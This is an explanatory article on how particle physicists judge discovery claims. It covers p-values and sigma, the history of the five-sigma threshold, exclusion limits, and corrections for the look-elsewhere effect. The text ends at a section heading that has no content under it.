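# Discovery thresholds and retracted claims in large physics experiments

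## What a claim of discovery means in a large physics experiment

Particle physics experiments mostly count events, such as collisions of a certain kind, decays of a certain particle, or flashes of light in a tank or crystal. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts how many of these events a detector should record, and physicists look for counts that depart from the prediction. A departure can come from a new particle, but it can also come from chance, a fault in the apparatus, or an error in the prediction. By convention, physicists call a result a discovery only when chance alone would produce a departure that large less than about once in 3.5 million tries, a threshold they call "five sigma". Several claims have met or far exceeded this threshold and still been wrong.

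### Null hypothesis, p-value and sigma

Analysts start by assuming that nothing new is present, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. In a search for a new particle, this means assuming that known processes, the "background", produced every event in the data. The analysts work out what data to expect and then calculate a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those they observed if the null hypothesis is true.

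Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, gives the example of a counting experiment in which the background should produce one event on average and the detector records ten. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, so the background alone would produce ten or more events in about one run out of nine million. If the background averaged ten events, the detector would have to record about 31 for the result to be as surprising. Thirteen would be unremarkable, since the background alone would produce thirteen or more in about one run out of five.

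Probabilities this small are awkward to compare, so physicists convert each probability p to sigma, the number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution (the bell curve) at which the upper tail has the same probability. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (Cowan, 2013) gives the conversion as Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Z is the significance in sigma and Φ(Z) is the share of the bell curve below Z. The data need not follow a bell curve, because the conversion only makes the size of the probability easier to grasp.

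| Significance | One-sided p-value | About one chance in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sigma | 0.159 | 6 |
| 2 sigma | 0.0228 | 44 |
| 3 sigma | 0.00135 | 740 |
| 4 sigma | 0.0000317 | 32,000 |
| 5 sigma | 0.000000287 | 3.5 million |

"One-sided" means that the p-value counts only departures in the direction a signal would cause, usually an excess of events. Counting departures in both directions doubles the p-value, so three sigma corresponds to 0.0027. Both versions are in use. The steps in the table are uneven, with the p-value falling by a factor of seven from one sigma to two and by a factor of about 110 from four to five.

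### Why a p-value is not the chance that the claim is false

Suppose someone claims to foresee coin tosses and calls eight out of ten correctly. A person who is guessing does at least that well 5.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.055. This figure is calculated by assuming that the claimant is guessing, so it cannot also be the probability that the claimant is guessing, and it does not imply a 94.5% chance that the claimant can foresee tosses. If a thousand people without this ability tried, about 55 would call eight or more tosses correctly, all by luck. Calculating the probability that a successful claimant has the ability also requires knowing how plausible foresight was beforehand.

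*Five sigma revisited* (Lyons, 2023) illustrates the same point with an example. The chance that a murderer eats toast for breakfast may be 60%, while the chance that someone who eats toast for breakfast is a murderer is about one in a million.

Even good newspapers often make this mistake. In July 2012 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle tied to the mechanism that gives other elementary particles their mass. The teams, ATLAS and CMS, are named after their detectors. CMS correctly said that the probability of background alone producing an excess at least as large as the one it saw was about one in three million. *Explaining 5-sigma for the Higgs*, a review of the coverage by Understanding Uncertainty, a Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, found that most outlets had turned this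 into a statement about how likely the particle was to exist. The Daily Telegraph, for example, said that five sigma made a result 99.99997 per cent likely to be genuine.

The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a standard reference in the field, lists other factors that affect how strongly anyone should believe in a new effect: the plausibility of the proposed signal, how well it describes the data, confidence in the model behind the p-value, and the number of places the analysts looked.

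### Statistical and systematic uncertainty

Statistical uncertainty comes from the finite amount of data and shrinks as data accumulate. Systematic uncertainty comes from possible errors in instruments, calibration or assumptions, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, the average of a hundred readings from a bathroom scale is more reliable than any single reading, but if the scale reads two kilograms heavy, the average will too. Particle physicists usually quote the two uncertainties separately so that readers can judge whether running the experiment for longer would help.

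Systematic uncertainties are harder to estimate than statistical ones, and a sigma value is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate used to calculate it. If a measurement is 50 units above the predicted value and has an uncertainty of 10 units, nearly all of it systematic, the excess is five sigma. But if the analysts were too optimistic about their instrument and the true uncertainty is 20 units, the excess is only 2.5 sigma. The p-value rises from about 3 in 10 million to about 6 in 1,000. As Lyons points out, doubling the uncertainty has increased the p-value by a factor of about 20,000.

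The damage is smaller when the systematic uncertainty does not dominate. Physicists usually treat the statistical and systematic uncertainties as independent and combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A statistical uncertainty of 8 and a systematic one of 6 therefore combine to 10, and the same excess again stands at five sigma. Doubling the systematic uncertainty to 12 raises the total to 14.4 and lowers the significance to about 3.5 sigma. Two results announced at five sigma can therefore differ greatly in how fragile they are. For fragile results, Bob Cousins, a physicist on CMS, has recommended calculating how much larger the systematic uncertainty would have to be to bring the significance down to five sigma, and then asking whether an error of that size is believable.

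No such check catches an effect that nobody thought of, because it is not included in the sum. Junk and Lyons (2021) point out in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* that a systematic error outside the quoted uncertainty can produce a false discovery at any level of significance. In their account, a five sigma result makes statistical fluctuation an implausible explanation, so that the argument can move to the apparatus and the assumptions.

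### "Evidence", "observation" and "discovery"

Support for a new effect usually builds up over months or years, and physicists use different words for different stages. By convention, according to *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019), a team may report "evidence for" a process at three sigma and the "discovery of" one at five sigma. Lyons says journals are very reluctant to allow the word "discovery" in a title, abstract or conclusion for a result below five sigma. Neighbouring fields have adopted only part of this convention. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) recommends three sigma for a claim of "evidence", after correcting for the number of signals searched for, but makes no recommendation about "discovery".

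"Observation" is the least precise of the three terms. It normally means five sigma as well, but physicists tend to prefer it for something they already expected to see. ATLAS and CMS both used it for collisions that produce four top quarks at once, which the Standard Model predicts, and Lyons remarks that a rate of zero would have been more surprising. Usage is not strict, though, and the 2012 papers on the Higgs boson also had "observation" in their titles.

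The top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, went through these stages in the 1990s. CDF and D0, two experiments at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, at first had p-values of around one in a thousand, and argued that this was too weak for a discovery. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* records that with roughly twice the data and the same analysis procedure, the p-values fell to one in a million for CDF and two in a million for D0. Both teams then claimed observation. On the one-sided scale, these p-values are about 4.8 and 4.6 sigma, slightly below the usual threshold of five, which was and to some extent still is a rule of thumb.

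Most searches find nothing. The team then publishes an exclusion limit, a statement that the data rule out an effect above a given size, by convention at 95% confidence. This standard is far lower than the one for discovery. Physicists accept up to a 5% chance of excluding a real effect, but only about a 3 in 10 million chance of announcing one that does not exist. Junk and Lyons defend the difference by arguing that a false exclusion is much less embarrassing than a false discovery, and that most proposed new particles do not exist.

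### How a collaboration works

Embarrassment over a retracted claim matters because so many people share it. ATLAS reports in *The Collaboration* that it has over 5,500 members at more than 170 institutions, with about 3,000 scientific authors. CMS has more than 6,000 members, according to CERN's *CMS welcomes new management for 2026–2028*. Both work at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 27-kilometre ring for colliding protons. Neutrino experiments are smaller, often with several hundred to a little over a thousand physicists.

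A collaboration of this kind is a federation of universities and laboratories. Under the CMS constitution (CMS, 2015), a Collaboration Board of the member institutions makes the major decisions and elects a spokesperson, who directs the experiment and represents it to CERN, other physicists and the public. ATLAS has a similar board, which elects its spokesperson every two years.

Small teams carry out the analyses. As CMS describes the process for its papers, a team first takes a proposal to one of the working groups, each devoted to a subject such as the Higgs boson or the top quark. When the group's conveners think the work is far enough along, the team presents it to colleagues at a "pre-approval" meeting, and a review committee, typically of three people, then questions the team. Two weeks before giving an approval talk to the collaboration, the team freezes its documentation so that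 members can read it. The draft paper also circulates among everyone who will sign it, and the authors and reviewers read the whole text a final time before it goes to a journal.

A result is usually public before the journal's anonymous referees see the paper. Collaborations present preliminary versions at conferences once their own reviewers have approved them, and they post the manuscript as a preprint, a public copy that a journal has not yet reviewed. Most of the checking before an announcement is therefore internal. Junk and Lyons think highly of this internal review, but they concede that a collaboration's members can repeat the same arguments to each other until they stop noticing the objections, and that referees sometimes find faults that thousands of authors missed.

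The author list is a poor guide to who did the work. CMS lists names alphabetically under each institution. Physicists qualify as authors after a year's membership and normally remain authors for a year after they leave. Any of them may decline to sign a particular paper. An outsider could infer little from one or two missing names, but if a sizeable fraction of a collaboration refused to sign, readers would have good reason to doubt the result.

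### How a claim ends

A claim is retracted when a journal formally removes it, withdrawn when its authors give it up, and superseded when a later result replaces it without any formal removal. A superseded paper stays in the journal as it was, so a reader who comes across it alone may not know that anything has changed. For example, LHCb, another experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, reported an anomaly in the decays of particles called B mesons, then superseded that result in December 2022 with a new value much closer to the Standard Model. The analysts appear to have overlooked a source of background in the original result.

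Some claims lapse. In 1981 a group at Stanford reported fractional electric charges on small niobium spheres, possible evidence that quarks can exist outside larger particles. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the group try a blind analysis, in which analysts fix their methods before they can see the result. The group published no further results.

Five later claims failed, or ran into trouble, for different reasons:

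- DAMA/LIBRA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, has long reported a yearly rise and fall in its count rate and attributes it to dark matter; other experiments with the same detector material have not found the effect, and the collaboration has not withdrawn the claim.
- In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported, at six sigma, neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and Symmetry, a particle physics magazine, traces the result to a loose fibre-optic cable.
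- In 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced signs of gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe, but a later analysis that allowed for dust in our own galaxy left no significant signal.
- In 2015 ATLAS and CMS both saw an excess of photon pairs at an energy of 750 GeV, about 800 times the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, and the excess was absent from the larger data samples of 2016.
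- The measured magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, stood about four sigma from the theoretical prediction in 2023, until theorists revised the prediction and the discrepancy largely disappeared.

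## Where the five-sigma threshold came from and the reasons given for it

The five-sigma threshold began as advice about one kind of search. In the 1960s many physicists worked with bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. The new particles they hoped to find mostly decayed too quickly to leave a trail, so they looked for the decay products. They took two or three of the particles from a collision and calculated the mass of a single particle that could have decayed into them. They repeated this for thousands of collisions and plotted the masses in a histogram. A real particle would appear as a bump at its mass, but a chance cluster of entries could look the same.

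### Rosenfeld's calculation

In *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?* (1968), Arthur Rosenfeld reviewed claims to have found "far-out" mesons, whose properties a quark and an antiquark could not produce together. He concluded that there was no evidence for any of them. He also estimated how many opportunities for a fluke physicists were creating each year, and concluded that chance would produce about as many claims as had been published.

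American laboratories had measured about 1.4 million collisions in the year to August 1967. Rosenfeld guessed that other countries added half as many again, making about 2 million. Most of these collisions produced four charged particles, which form six pairs and four triples, so each gave ten masses to plot. If there was also an uncharged particle, the number rose to 25. Over all types of collision, this came to about 35 million masses a year. A typical published histogram had 2,500 entries, so physicists were producing roughly 15,000 histograms a year.

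The hardest number to estimate was how many misleading bumps each histogram could contain. A typical histogram had 40 bins, and a bump could be one or more bins wide and start almost anywhere. But sensible physicists ignored very narrow bumps and looked for supporting evidence. Rosenfeld estimated 10 to 100 potential bumps per histogram and used 10 to be conservative. That gives 150,000 a year, which he rounded down to "at least 100,000".

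Chance produces a four-sigma excess about once in 32,000 tries. At a rate of 100,000 potential bumps a year, physicists should have expected about three such flukes annually and more than a hundred at three sigma. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, calculate that the same rate would produce a five-sigma fluke about every 35 years.

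That last figure depends heavily on the inputs. With 100 misleading bumps per histogram instead of 10, there would be a five-sigma fluke every two or three years. Rosenfeld also noted that the American measurement rate was doubling every two years. At that pace, the number of bumps would have grown 32-fold in ten years, producing a five-sigma fluke about once a year.

Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for effects of nearly five sigma before trying to explain them. He thought experimenters, who might have spent a year and a million dollars on a result, could publish a smaller bump but should treat it only as a reason to repeat the experiment. He did not expect the wait to be impossibly long, because doubling the data multiplies the significance of a real effect by about the square root of two. A real three-sigma bump should therefore grow to about 4.2 sigma.

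Rosenfeld's example of what happened otherwise was the kappa, a supposed particle. Experimenters had reported five impressive bumps and several smaller ones. Every attempt to confirm one of them had failed, although the new experiment often reported a kappa in a different reaction. Rosenfeld compared this to flying saucers, which keep appearing but always in different places. He estimated that physicists plotted about 400 histograms a year that covered the kappa's mass, enough to produce about one three-sigma fluke a year. He had the impression that new claims were appearing at about that rate.

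### The GAME program

Rosenfeld's colleague Gerald Lynch tested physicists' judgement of bumps with a computer program called GAME. When someone arrived with a new four-sigma bump, Lynch drew a smooth curve through the data, as if the bump were a fluke. The program then generated 100 histograms by sampling randomly from the curve and printed them with the real histogram at a random place in the pile. Colleagues looked through the pile for the most surprising histogram and often chose a simulated one.

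Grosso and colleagues retell Luis Alvarez's story of the first trial, in which an experimenter looked through a pile containing his own histogram and fake ones. He judged two of the fakes significant and rejected everything else, including his own histogram.

GAME dealt with bumps already in the data, but experimenters could also make a bump larger. A physicist who noticed one would often try different selections of events to see whether it became clearer. Rosenfeld warned that two or three sigma could easily become "four" or "five" in this way, and that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm". A five-sigma threshold therefore gives the protection he calculated only if analysts choose their selections without looking at the bump.

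### From advice to convention

Physicists did not turn this advice into a rule for about another 25 years. The philosopher Kent Staley's *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics* summarises research by the historian Allan Franklin, who found that physicists began quoting departures from background in sigma in the 1960s. Some discovery papers gave no probability. The team that announced the eta meson in 1961, for example, reported the numbers of events it had expected from background and had seen, with a histogram that showed a clear peak.

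The CMS physicist Tommaso Dorigo points out on the website Science 2.0 that nobody applied a five-sigma criterion even to the W and Z bosons, the carriers of the weak force, which CERN teams found in the early 1980s. Carlo Rubbia convinced his audience with a handful of events, and he shared the 1984 Nobel Prize for the work.

The five-sigma convention took hold with the top quark, which CDF and D0 claimed to have observed in 1995. A year earlier, CDF had claimed only "evidence" for the quark, at 2.8 sigma, although its estimate of the mass, 174 GeV, was very close to the modern value. *Pragmatic warrant for frequentist statistical practice* (Staley, 2016) puts the 1995 results at 5.0 and 4.6 sigma, so one of the two results that established the convention fell below five sigma. Franklin's survey of two leading physics journals shows that the distinction between "evidence" and "observation",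 and its link to five sigma, became fixed over the following two decades.

By 2009 physicists were using the threshold even where Rosenfeld's reasoning did not apply. That year CDF and D0 announced that they had observed top quarks produced singly instead of in pairs. They already knew the quark's mass, the signal could appear in only one way, and according to Dorigo nobody he knew doubted that the process existed. He argues that three sigma should have been enough, but the teams spent years collecting the data needed for five.

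The Higgs boson made the threshold famous. Dorigo recalls that most experienced experimenters were convinced by December 2011, when ATLAS and CMS both had excesses of around three sigma at the same mass. Both teams formally announced the discovery the following July, when they had reached about five sigma. Even then, the threshold was applied slightly less strictly than newspapers suggested. Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, notes that CMS reached five sigma with its two most sensitive decay modes, but 4.9 when it included the other modes it had planned to use.

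No official body has ever set the five-sigma rule. Joe Incandela, who led CMS at the time, told Staley that physicists do not regard five sigma as absolutely necessary or assume that every five-sigma result is correct. Cousins writes of a "mythology" of five sigma. He thinks the original reasoning made sense for the bump hunts of the 1960s, but that many physicists no longer know where the number came from and some apply it without much thought. For example, they sometimes require five sigma even after correcting for the number of places searched, although the threshold was set that high mainly to allow for this.

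### Do the reasons support a single number?

Shortly after the Higgs announcement, the statistician Tony O'Hagan, prompted by his colleague Dennis Lindley, asked physicists why they required such extreme evidence. He argued that this made sense only if the Higgs boson had been very improbable beforehand or a false announcement would have been disastrous, and he thought neither was true. Physicists have given several different arguments for the threshold, both in their replies to him and elsewhere.

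One reason given for the five-sigma threshold is that many three-sigma claims have disappeared. That is a good reason to ask for more than three sigma, but a weaker reason to stop at five, because claims above five sigma have disappeared too. Staley mentions a particle apparently made of five quarks, which the H1 experiment in Hamburg reported in 2004 at 6.2 sigma, and an erroneous result that Franklin found at 20 sigma. A threshold high enough to block those claims would also have blocked most genuine discoveries.

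Of the reasons given for the threshold, only the number of searches is supported by a calculation. A bump is less significant when physicists have looked for one in many places. They call this the look-elsewhere effect, and its size varies enormously from one search to another. Rosenfeld's figures imply accepting one false alarm every 35 years from 100,000 potential bumps a year. Someone who looked in only one place each year could have the same rate of false alarms with a threshold of 1.9 sigma.

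Physicists can now correct for the range covered by a single search, but they cannot easily correct for all the other searches in progress. Cowan doubts that anyone could clearly define what counts as having looked. Grosso and colleagues see this as a reason to keep five sigma but to apply it after correcting for the individual search. Every search for new physics would then have the same margin against flukes that the correction does not cover. This is probably the best argument for a uniform threshold, although the size of the margin would still be a matter of judgement.

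Another common argument is that systematic uncertainties may be larger than the analysts think, and a five-sigma excess can survive a bigger underestimate than a three-sigma one. But the margin a result needs depends on the apparatus and the background, so this argument supports a threshold that varies with the experiment. The teams that searched for single top quarks had studied most of their backgrounds for years, while the first users of a new technique may have little idea how large their errors could be.

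The same goes for low plausibility. Rosenfeld himself wanted different criteria for ordinary and far-out particles because physicists expected to find only the ordinary ones. Lyons has since proposed thresholds that depend partly on how surprising a claim would be.

Many physicists also point to the consequences of a false alarm. One of those who replied to O'Hagan said that the search for the Higgs boson had taken some 45 years, tens of thousands of scientists and engineers, and billions of dollars. Cousins told Staley that a mistaken announcement would have added to public scepticism about science. Staley considers such consequences a legitimate part of the decision, along with the benefits of a correct announcement, which lets other physicists build on the result. This answers O'Hagan's question about the Higgs boson, but the harms and benefits would differ for a routine measurement.

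Weak evidence can also still lead to expensive decisions when the threshold for "discovery" is high. At LEP, the collider that previously occupied the Large Hadron Collider's tunnel, the ALEPH experiment saw signs of a Higgs boson at 114 GeV. The signs fell short of three sigma, and came to only 1.7 sigma when averaged with the results of LEP's other three experiments. Some physicists still argued for running LEP longer, which according to Science 2.0 threatened the schedule for building the Large Hadron Collider.

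Incandela's more practical reason was that results often lose a sigma as data accumulate or the analysis changes. A result that falls from five sigma to four is still solid, while one that falls from four to three is marginal. This explains why a team might want some room to spare, but it depends on four sigma being good enough, and a team with a very stable analysis would need less room.

Cowan objects to using one number for all these purposes. A p-value measures only how easily the background could have fluctuated to produce the data, and combining it with concerns about plausibility, the consequences of a false claim and instrument error makes each of them harder to assess. He thinks that, after a reasonable correction for the look-elsewhere effect, physicists stop worrying about flukes at around three sigma. After that, they want to know whether they have found something new or made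 a systematic error, and a higher sigma value does little to answer that question.

### Can anyone know a probability of one in 3.5 million?

Some statisticians doubt that a five-sigma p-value can be taken literally, because the calculation relies on the far tail of a probability distribution. Christian Hennig, commenting on Staley's essay, pointed out that there is always little data on the extreme tails and that observations are never perfectly independent. If the real tail is slightly fatter than the assumed one, an event with a supposed probability of one in 3.5 million could be many times more likely.

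For event counts, physicists have a good reply. They can use the sigma scale without assuming a bell curve, and unlike researchers who study patients or voters, they have strong theoretical reasons to trust the distribution they do use. Cousins says physicists believe quantum mechanics is the world's most perfect mechanism for random sampling. Particles of the same type are exactly identical, and each collision is a fresh draw with fixed probabilities, so the counts should follow the Poisson distribution or a close relative even far into the tail.

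But this reply assumes that physicists know the average number of background events, and they often have to estimate it. They usually describe the uncertainty in that estimate with a bell curve, mostly because they have nothing better. In another article on Science 2.0, Dorigo gives the example of analysts who expect three background events, with an uncertainty of 20%, and observe 17. If the 20% is right and the bell curve is a fair description, the p-value is about 1 in 4 million, which is just over five sigma. If the uncertainty is really 200%, the p-value is 0.025, and the result is unremarkable.

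Dorigo based the example loosely on a real mistake. In 1984 Rubbia claimed to have found the top quark based on about a dozen events, when background simulations were not precise enough to support the claim. Dorigo thinks the neighbouring experiment, UA2, would probably have found the same excess in a similar search because it would have relied on the same theory, so the statisticians' objection stands on this point.

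### Why exclusion needs only 95% confidence

The 95% confidence level for exclusion limits corresponds to only about 1.6 sigma. Grosso and colleagues trace it to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who adopted 5% as a convenient level. They defend the gap between this and the five-sigma standard for discovery by comparing the consequences of a mistake. A false discovery may lead theorists and experimenters to reorganise their work around a particle that does not exist, whereas someone can still find a wrongly excluded particle later with more data. This argument is fair as long as someone does repeat the search.

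Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, the LEP experiments had excluded a Higgs boson lighter than 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence. Grosso and colleagues expect that most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a significant signal had later appeared below that mass.

The difference also has a statistical reason. Suppose a team searches for a particle at a thousand possible masses. If the particle does not exist, a fluke at any of those masses could look like a discovery, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of masses tested. A particle that does exist can be wrongly excluded only at its true mass, so that risk stays at 5% however many other masses the team tests. Exclusion limits therefore need no correction for the look-elsewhere effect.

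A 95% standard creates a different problem, since it lets an experiment exclude signals it could not detect. Suppose the background should produce three events on average and the detector records none. The background alone would give this result 5.0% of the time. A very weak signal that added a tenth of an event on average would lower the figure to 4.5%. A simple test at 95% confidence would then exclude the signal, although the experiment could not have distinguished it from background. Cowan points out that such a test would exclude one in twenty of all the models to which the experiment was insensitive.

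Most collider searches avoid this with a method called CLs, developed at LEP. It divides the probability of seeing so few events with the signal present by the probability of seeing so few from background alone, and excludes the signal only if the ratio is 0.05 or less. For the very weak signal the ratio is 0.90, so it is not excluded. With no events recorded, the team can exclude only signals that would have added about three events or more.

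## The look-elsewhere effect: correcting for how many places were searched

In 2011 CMS recorded more pairs of photons at a mass of 124 GeV than background should have produced, an early sign of the Higgs boson. If the team had planned to look only at 124 GeV, background would have had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of producing an excess that large. This is the local p-value, which corresponds to 3.1 sigma. But the team had searched every mass from 110 to 150 GeV and would have been just as interested in an excess at 118 or 140. *Search for the standard model Higgs boson decaying into two photons* (2012) puts the chance that background would produce a similar or larger excess anywhere in that range at 3.9%. This is the global p-value, which corresponds to 1.8 sigma.

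The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one, which here is about 42. It grows with the width of the search. When ATLAS and CMS combined several decay modes and searched from 110 to 600 GeV, their 2011 excesses had local significances of 2.9 and 3.1 sigma. According to *The Higgs Boson in the Standard Model* (2012), the global values were roughly 1 and 1.5 sigma. Background alone reaches one sigma about once in six tries, so a low global significance means that chance is still a reasonable explanation. It does not rule out a real signal, and in this case the particle was real.

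*Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as repairing a mismatch. Analysts pick the highest peak in a whole range of masses, then compare it with what chance would produce at a single mass. If they instead compared it with the highest peak from each of many simulated sets of background data, they would need no correction. However, to test a five-sigma result this way, they would have to simulate and scan around ten million data sets.

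### The method of Gross and Vitells

Multiplying the local p-value by the number of masses tested is quick but usually overcorrects. Tests at 124.0 and 124.1 GeV use nearly the same events, so they are not separate chances for a fluke. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, showed how to estimate the correction from about a hundred simulated data sets, using earlier results by the statistician R. B. Davies.

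At each mass, analysts fit the data twice, once with background alone and once with a signal added at that mass. They calculate a test statistic, q, which measures how much adding the signal improves the fit. When the only unknown at a given mass is the strength of the signal, q is roughly the square of the local significance, so five sigma corresponds to q = 25. A plot of q against mass is a curve that rises and falls, and its highest peak marks the most significant excess.

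To rise above some level c, the curve must either start above c at the edge of the range or cross c from below at least once. Davies used this to show that the global p-value is at most the local p-value plus the average number of upward crossings of c. When c is high, a data set almost never has two upward crossings, so this bound is very close to the true global p-value.

Crossings of q = 25 are too rare to count in a few simulations. But Davies had also worked out that, with one unknown signal strength, the average number of crossings of a level c falls in proportion to e^(−c/2) as c rises. Analysts can therefore count crossings at a low level, where nearly every simulated data set has several, and extrapolate to a high one.

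Gross and Vitells tried this on an imaginary search for a bump on a smooth background. In 100 simulated data sets without a signal, the curve crossed q = 0.5 an average of 4.34 times. Extrapolating down to q = 0 gives N = 5.58, which they interpret as the effective number of independent regions in the range. For a large local significance Z, the trial factor is then

trial factor ≈ 1 + N√(π/2) · Z

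With N = 5.58 and Z = 5, this comes to about 36. The local p-value of 2.87 in 10 million becomes about 1 in 97,000, so a local significance of five sigma corresponds to a global significance of about 4.3 sigma. Gross and Vitells compared their estimates with about a million simulated data sets and found excellent agreement for small p-values.

The correction depends on Z as well as on the number of regions because the mass is free to move within each region, so the fit can shift the signal until it sits on top of a fluctuation. This shift raises the significance more when the peak is tall. At three sigma, the trial factor in the same example is only about 22. Even so, a three-sigma result falls to about 1.9 sigma, a bigger loss than at five sigma, because a one-sigma step changes the probability much less at lower significance.

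N depends on the width of the signal as well as the range searched. A detector that measures mass precisely can distinguish more places where a narrow bump could appear. Grosso and colleagues simulated a search over a range 50 times the width of the signal. For a local excess of about 3.2 sigma, the crossing method gave a trial factor of 52, and 300,000 complete simulated scans gave 50. Physicists often estimate the factor by dividing the range by the width. This works near three sigma, but at five sigma the true factor is about one and a half times that estimate.

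### The Higgs boson figures

By July 2012 ATLAS had a local significance of 5.9 sigma. *Observation of a new particle in the search for the Standard Model* (2012) reports its global significance as 5.1 sigma for the range 110 to 600 GeV. The CMS paper, *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012), reports 5.0 sigma locally and 4.5 or 4.6 sigma globally, depending on the range. The trial factors below are approximate because they are calculated from these rounded significances.

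| Experiment | Range searched (GeV) | Local significance | Global significance | Trial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 110–600 | 5.9 | 5.1 | about 100 |
| ATLAS | 110–150 | 5.9 | 5.3 | about 30 |
| CMS | 110–145 | 5.0 | 4.5 | about 12 |
| CMS | 115–130 | 5.0 | 4.6 | about 7 |

Zhang and colleagues give a trial factor of 20 to 30 for the Higgs searches, which is too low for the full ATLAS range. But even a factor of 100 reduced the significance of the ATLAS result by only 0.8 sigma.

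ATLAS passed five sigma after the correction and CMS did not. The difference mattered less because the two experiments found their excesses at nearly the same mass. For anyone checking the CMS data only at the mass ATLAS had found, CMS's 5.0 sigma needed almost no correction.

### What counts as "elsewhere"

Gross and Vitells showed how to calculate the correction for a given range, but choosing the range takes judgement, even for a single plot. Grosso and colleagues suggest ending a search for the Higgs boson at the mass where the experiment could no longer detect it. They would keep masses that earlier experiments had excluded, because an exclusion at 95% confidence is weak. Leaving out masses that the same experiment excluded a year earlier would also mean ignoring its new data there.

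A wider definition includes every plot in a programme of searches. CDF sorted its collisions into 399 categories and scanned 5,036 mass distributions for anything unusual. In such a search, analysts simulate background for all the plots and record the most significant bump in any of them. Repeating this many times shows how often chance would produce a bump at least as significant as the one in the data.

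Several decay modes can count as one place to look. The Standard Model predicts how often a Higgs boson of a given mass decays in each way, so ATLAS and CMS could combine the modes in one fit and correct only for the unknown mass. For a new particle with unknown decay rates, each mode that analysts test separately is another chance for a fluke. Grosso and colleagues simulated a search with six such modes. Scanning over masses in one mode gave a trial factor of about 100, so testing six modes added much less to the correction than scanning over masses did.

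The widest definition would include every search at a laboratory, but nobody formally corrects for that many. Physicists assume that each search has its own motivation, and they rely on the high threshold to cover the rest, much as Rosenfeld did when he counted the whole field's histograms. Grosso and colleagues point out that a graduate student, the convener of a search programme, the spokesperson of an experiment and the director of a laboratory could all calculate different global p-values for the same bump. A three-sigma excess might excite the student but be routine for the spokesperson.

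None of these people would be wrong, but their answers are not interchangeable. Teams usually correct for the range of their own analysis, which is the easiest definition for others to reproduce. Lyons recommends choosing the definition before the analysis and stating it in the paper. Choosing it beforehand stops a team from seeing where the bump is and then picking a range that makes it look more significant.

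### Looking again as data accumulate

Physicists can also search the same place repeatedly. If a team checks its results every month and announces a discovery as soon as they pass five sigma, each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross that threshold. Some physicists call this "keep-looking bias".

Repeatedly checking the data as they accumulate has little effect at five sigma because each check shares most of its data with the previous one. Grosso and colleagues cite a result from probability theory that the largest significance produced by chance grows only as √(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of events, which is about 2.3 for a million events and 2.6 for a trillion. Internal studies at CDF and CMS also found a modest effect. Collaborations usually analyse a few large batches of data instead of checking continuously. Repeated checks matter more when the threshold is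 lower or when a result stays close to it for a long time.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a clinical trial before it ends, so they often plan a few interim checks and set a stricter threshold for each. E-values allow any number of checks without a schedule. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A simple example is the probability of the data under a specified signal hypothesis divided by their probability under the null hypothesis.

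Statisticians often explain e-values as a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair or unfavorable if the hypothesis is true. Each new batch of data multiplies the gambler's money by that batch's e-value. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks the balance. For protection equivalent to five sigma, the gambler would have to reach about $3.5 million.

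E-values also carry a penalty for searching many masses. The gambler has to divide the dollar among the masses before seeing the data, so a signal at any one of them multiplies only a small stake. The penalty is similar to that of a trial factor, but the analysts apply it at the start and have to state where they are looking. Grosso and colleagues see no reason to replace p-values in an ordinary analysis of a fixed data set. They also note that it is unclear how to construct powerful e-values for a search that does not specify a signal.

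### Why machine learning makes the correction harder

Searches without a specified signal have become more common with machine learning. In an ordinary bump hunt, analysts fix the shape of the signal and vary only its mass. A neural network trained on simulated examples of a particular signal is similar, because its training ends before it processes the real data. But some newer searches train a network on the real data to find any difference from the expected background. Such a network can fit a random fluctuation of almost any shape, in any combination of measured quantities, so it has in effect searched a huge number of places that nobody has listed.

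The method of Gross and Vitells does not generally work here, because it assumes that q follows a known distribution when there is no signal. Analysts can instead simulate background data and run the whole search on each simulated set, which gives a correct global p-value if the background model is accurate. But they have to retrain the network for each set. Five sigma requires ten million rounds of training, which would take too much computing time to be practical for most current models.

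There are cheaper options, but each has a cost:

- Analysts can train the network on half the data and test it on the other half. Fluctuations in the training half then cannot inflate the result, but the test has less data and may miss a weak signal.
- They can divide the data into several parts and test each part with a network trained on the others. This uses all the data for testing, but the networks share most of their training data, which leaves a small bias. Nobody has established how well corrections for this bias work at high significance.
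- They can restrict the network so that it cannot fit fine detail. It then fits fewer fluctuations, but it may also miss a narrow signal.

Analysts may also try several networks, or several settings of one network, and report the most striking result, which adds to the number of places searched. Grosso and colleagues recommend running all the versions on the same simulated data sets so that the correction accounts for the overlap between them.

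They would not accept a discovery from this kind of search alone. They propose treating a global significance of three sigma as enough to flag an anomaly, then looking for a specific signal in new data. The follow-up searches far fewer places, and its data do not contain the fluctuation that attracted attention.

### Should five sigma apply before or after the correction?

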